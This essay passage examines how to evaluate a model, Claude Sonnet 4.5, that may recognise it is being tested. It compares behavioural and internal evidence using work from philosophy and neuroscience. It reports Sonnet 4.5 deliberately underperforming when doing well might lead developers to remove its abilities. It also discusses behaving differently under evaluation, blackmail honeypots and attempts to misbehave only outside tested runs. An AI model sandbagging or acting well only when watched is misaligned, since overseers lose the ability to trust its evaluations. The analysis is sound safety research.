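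Recognising an evaluation doesn't always improve a model's score. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes underperformed on purpose when the prompt hinted that doing well would lead developers to remove its abilities. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware".

### The case for starting with behaviour

Neuroscientists had a related argument before anyone worried about language models recognising tests. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and four colleagues argued that new tools for recording and manipulating neurons had led their field to neglect the study of animal behaviour. Examining a single ostrich feather, for example, would not lead anyone to discover flight. They argued that neuroscientists must study the parts together with how the whole system behaves in its environment,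 and that hypotheses about neurons should start from careful observation of behaviour.

Friedman and Duede reuse their example of weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by producing an electric field and sensing distortions in it. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its own field so that they don't jam each other. Researchers mapped this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the fish's whole body. Others then watched the fish hunt and found that signals across the whole body mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while prey affect only a small patch. When researchers applied small, local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

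The honeypots may be like those whole-body signals, producing a clear response that is possibly specific to tests. A researcher could perfectly describe the circuits active during a honeypot and still know little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Krakauer's group would presumably want to observe the model in ordinary use first. Anthropic did some of this, using another model to check about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions while staff used it for ordinary programming. The monitor found a few careless actions, such as weak security settings, but no more concerning behaviour than in earlier models, and no attempt to hide such behaviour in the cases it caught.

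The comparison between fish and models fails for rare events. Fish hunt often, but a model may go years without a good opportunity to blackmail someone, so watching it program won't establish how it would respond to one. Researchers have to create the opportunity, which may then look artificial.

Friedman and Duede apply the argument to attempts to find beliefs inside language models. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Some researchers take a probe's success at detecting true statements to show what the model believes. But both belief and acceptance can guide action, cover many topics and be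 fairly consistent, so Friedman and Duede think a probe could be just as accurate for one as for the other. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see when the model stops acting as if the statement were true.

This distinction is useful for Sonnet 4.5. If the model believes it is being tested because the scenario is clumsy, a more realistic scenario should remove the belief. But it might instead assume it is being tested whenever it could do something drastic. Realism would then make little difference, and the model might make the same assumption in a real emergency. Anthropic has some behavioural evidence about this. The auditor normally filters out implausible scenarios, and without the filter Sonnet 4.5's scores for test recognition were about 25% higher. Its recognition therefore responds at least partly to evidence in the scenario,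 which the 14 directions couldn't have shown by themselves.

Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They suggest varying a model's instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. As an example, they describe a 2025 study by Geng and others, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The researchers didn't need to look inside the models to find that their stated views often changed after they had debated the subject or read about it, and that their choices shifted accordingly.

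By this standard, the honeypots are not a severe test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would behave well outside a test, because it would still pass if its good behaviour depended on recognising them. A severe test needs a scenario that the model takes to be real, and it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether it does. Asking the model could itself suggest a test, and if the model doesn't mention one, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. For someone who agrees with Friedman and Duede, evidence from inside the model is most useful for checking this. Psychologists often include a manipulation check to confirm that a treatment had its intended effect on the participants, and researchers could use features for fake or artificial content in the same way. Friedman and Duede mention that models may behave strategically when they detect observation, but leave open how behavioural tests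 should deal with it.

### Internal evidence as evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that evidence from inside a model could itself be a way of assessing the model, not only a check on other tests. It could locate the cause of a known fault, reveal bad reasoning behind a good answer, or warn of failures that nobody has yet seen. For this, they think, claims about a model's internals must meet three standards. An experiment must be able to prove them wrong. The method must find the same mechanism again on another run or with slightly different inputs. And the claims must predict what the model will do in untested conditions.

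They assess four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on their training data. In one study, a refusal feature found in chat conversations didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Concept bottleneck models, which must reach their answers through concepts labelled by experts, allow falsifiable claims but fail on prediction. Maps of what a model attends to fail all three. Probes come closest, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two.

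Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose it chooses the masculine because of a certain neuron. If every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, the neuron might represent doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might represent men. No example from that data can show which. Researchers need cases where a person has only one of the two properties, such as a man who isn't a doctor.

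The honeypots have the same defect, because they are all artificial and all invite the model to do wrong. A feature that becomes active on them could represent either property, so it would help to suppress the directions on harmful requests that don't look like tests. Lee and colleagues also complain that interventions often have inconsistent effects, as they did in the Sonnet 4.5 results. Suppressing each of the 14 directions reduced mentions of tests, but it led to misbehaviour for only some of them. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, it is odd that suppressing that recognition so often made no difference to its behaviour. Perhaps in those cases the suppression affected only whether the model mentioned the test.

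So the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 falls short of evaluation in this demanding sense. The random features gave it a real chance to fail, but nobody used the directions to predict a rate of misbehaviour in real use and then checked the prediction. The experiment still gave readers of the report a good reason to distrust a score of zero.

### Using each to correct the other

Williams and colleagues think the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading. Behaviour is what needs explaining, but it also narrows down the candidate mechanisms, since different algorithms tend to fail in different places. They recommend mapping a model's failures and odd cases in detail, which a benchmark score doesn't do. Like Craver, they don't treat any one level of mechanism as the real one. They think the best level depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how a model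 generalises or detect deception.

In the search for beliefs, the two kinds of work have corrected each other. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported a probe that could detect whether a model was processing a true statement. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probe failed when statements contained a "not", so it wasn't detecting anything as general as truth. They also argued that a state has to affect what the model does to count as a belief. Marks and Tegmark then built better sets of statements and intervened on the activations to see whether the model would then treat false statements as true.

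Something similar happened with Sonnet 4.5. The model's remarks led researchers to look for features, and suppressing those features changed the behaviour. That change needs further behavioural tests. This account fits the case well, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop investigating, because almost any result could lead to another round.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give a stronger reason for looking inside the model. Researchers can't try every input, so tests alone can't rule out unexpected failures. The paper's example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, and ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this mistake. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written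 name. Knowing this makes the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

They want an account of how the parts of a whole system work together, and they think such an account can pass severe tests of its own. Researchers studying an image classifier called InceptionV1 concluded that a circuit with about 50,000 parameters detects curves by combining simpler line detectors. One of them then used this description to set the weights of an artificial circuit by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. The copy probably would not have worked if the description had been badly wrong.

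Nobody had anything like a full account of how Sonnet 4.5 gets from noticing a clumsy scenario to refusing a bribe. Anthropic's researchers knew of some directions in the model's activations that seemed to matter, but not how the whole process worked. Kästner and Crook are right that tests can't cover everything. Their argument is a good reason to want a full account, but it doesn't make a partial one sufficient.

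### Prediction, repair and safety claims

How much internal evidence an evaluation needs depends on what someone wants to do with the result.

Behavioural tests are often enough to predict behaviour in new conditions that resemble those researchers have sampled. Geng and others could tell from behaviour alone that a long conversation may shift a model's views. Researchers can also test a wider range of conditions. Cherep and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison of trained walking controllers with a very simple rhythmic one that uses no sensor data. All did well on the usual benchmarks, but adding noise to the sensors made the trained controllers sharply worse, while the simple one kept working.

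Predicting a model's behaviour in new conditions requires evidence from inside the model when the model might react to the difference between those conditions and the tested ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the most useful level is the representation, where we can ask whether the model represents the scenario as artificial and whether its behaviour changes when it doesn't. A list of the attention heads involved would add little. Similarly, for CLIP, it was enough to know that the same neurons respond to words and pictures.

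Someone who wants to repair a fault needs to know a cause they can change, which need not be a small part of the network. When Anthropic trained Opus 4.5, it removed parts of the training process that had accidentally encouraged talk of tests, and stopped using prompts that resembled the honeypots. According to Hua, the new model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but its good behaviour seemed to depend less on recognising them. If that is right, the more important fault became less severe while its most visible symptom stayed the same. Developers who had looked only at how often the model mentioned tests would have thought the repair had failed.

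An internal repair needs evidence from an intervention, not just a correlation. It also needs behavioural tests afterwards, including tests of behaviour that shouldn't have changed. Such repairs are easier in concept bottleneck models than in most other models. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, doctors corrected the concepts that a model had identified in X-rays of arthritic knees, and its predictions improved significantly. This worked because experts had labelled the concepts in advance, which nobody has done for most of what a language model represents.

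Safety claims are the most demanding because they usually cover untested situations. Suppose a model does something terrible once in a million uses. The chance of seeing it at least once in 52,000 prompts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵²⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, even if the prompts are perfectly realistic. Evidence about what a model can do helps a little. Anthropic told models how many times they would run and asked them to misbehave only outside the tested runs, and none could do this reliably in a simulated deployment of more than 1,000 uses. That makes one deliberate strategy unlikely, but a model could also cause harm on rare occasions without any strategy.

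A claim that Sonnet 4.5 is safer than Sonnet 4 therefore needs evidence of how the whole model behaves, both in tests and in ordinary use. It also needs either some internal evidence about whether the model took the tests to be real, or a demonstration that this makes no difference. Anthropic had the behavioural evidence and part of the rest, and appropriately concluded only that Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessors, even with the worst steering. To claim that Sonnet 4.5 would never blackmail anyone, Anthropic would have had to show what stops it, and that the same thing would stop it when it had no reason to suspect a test.
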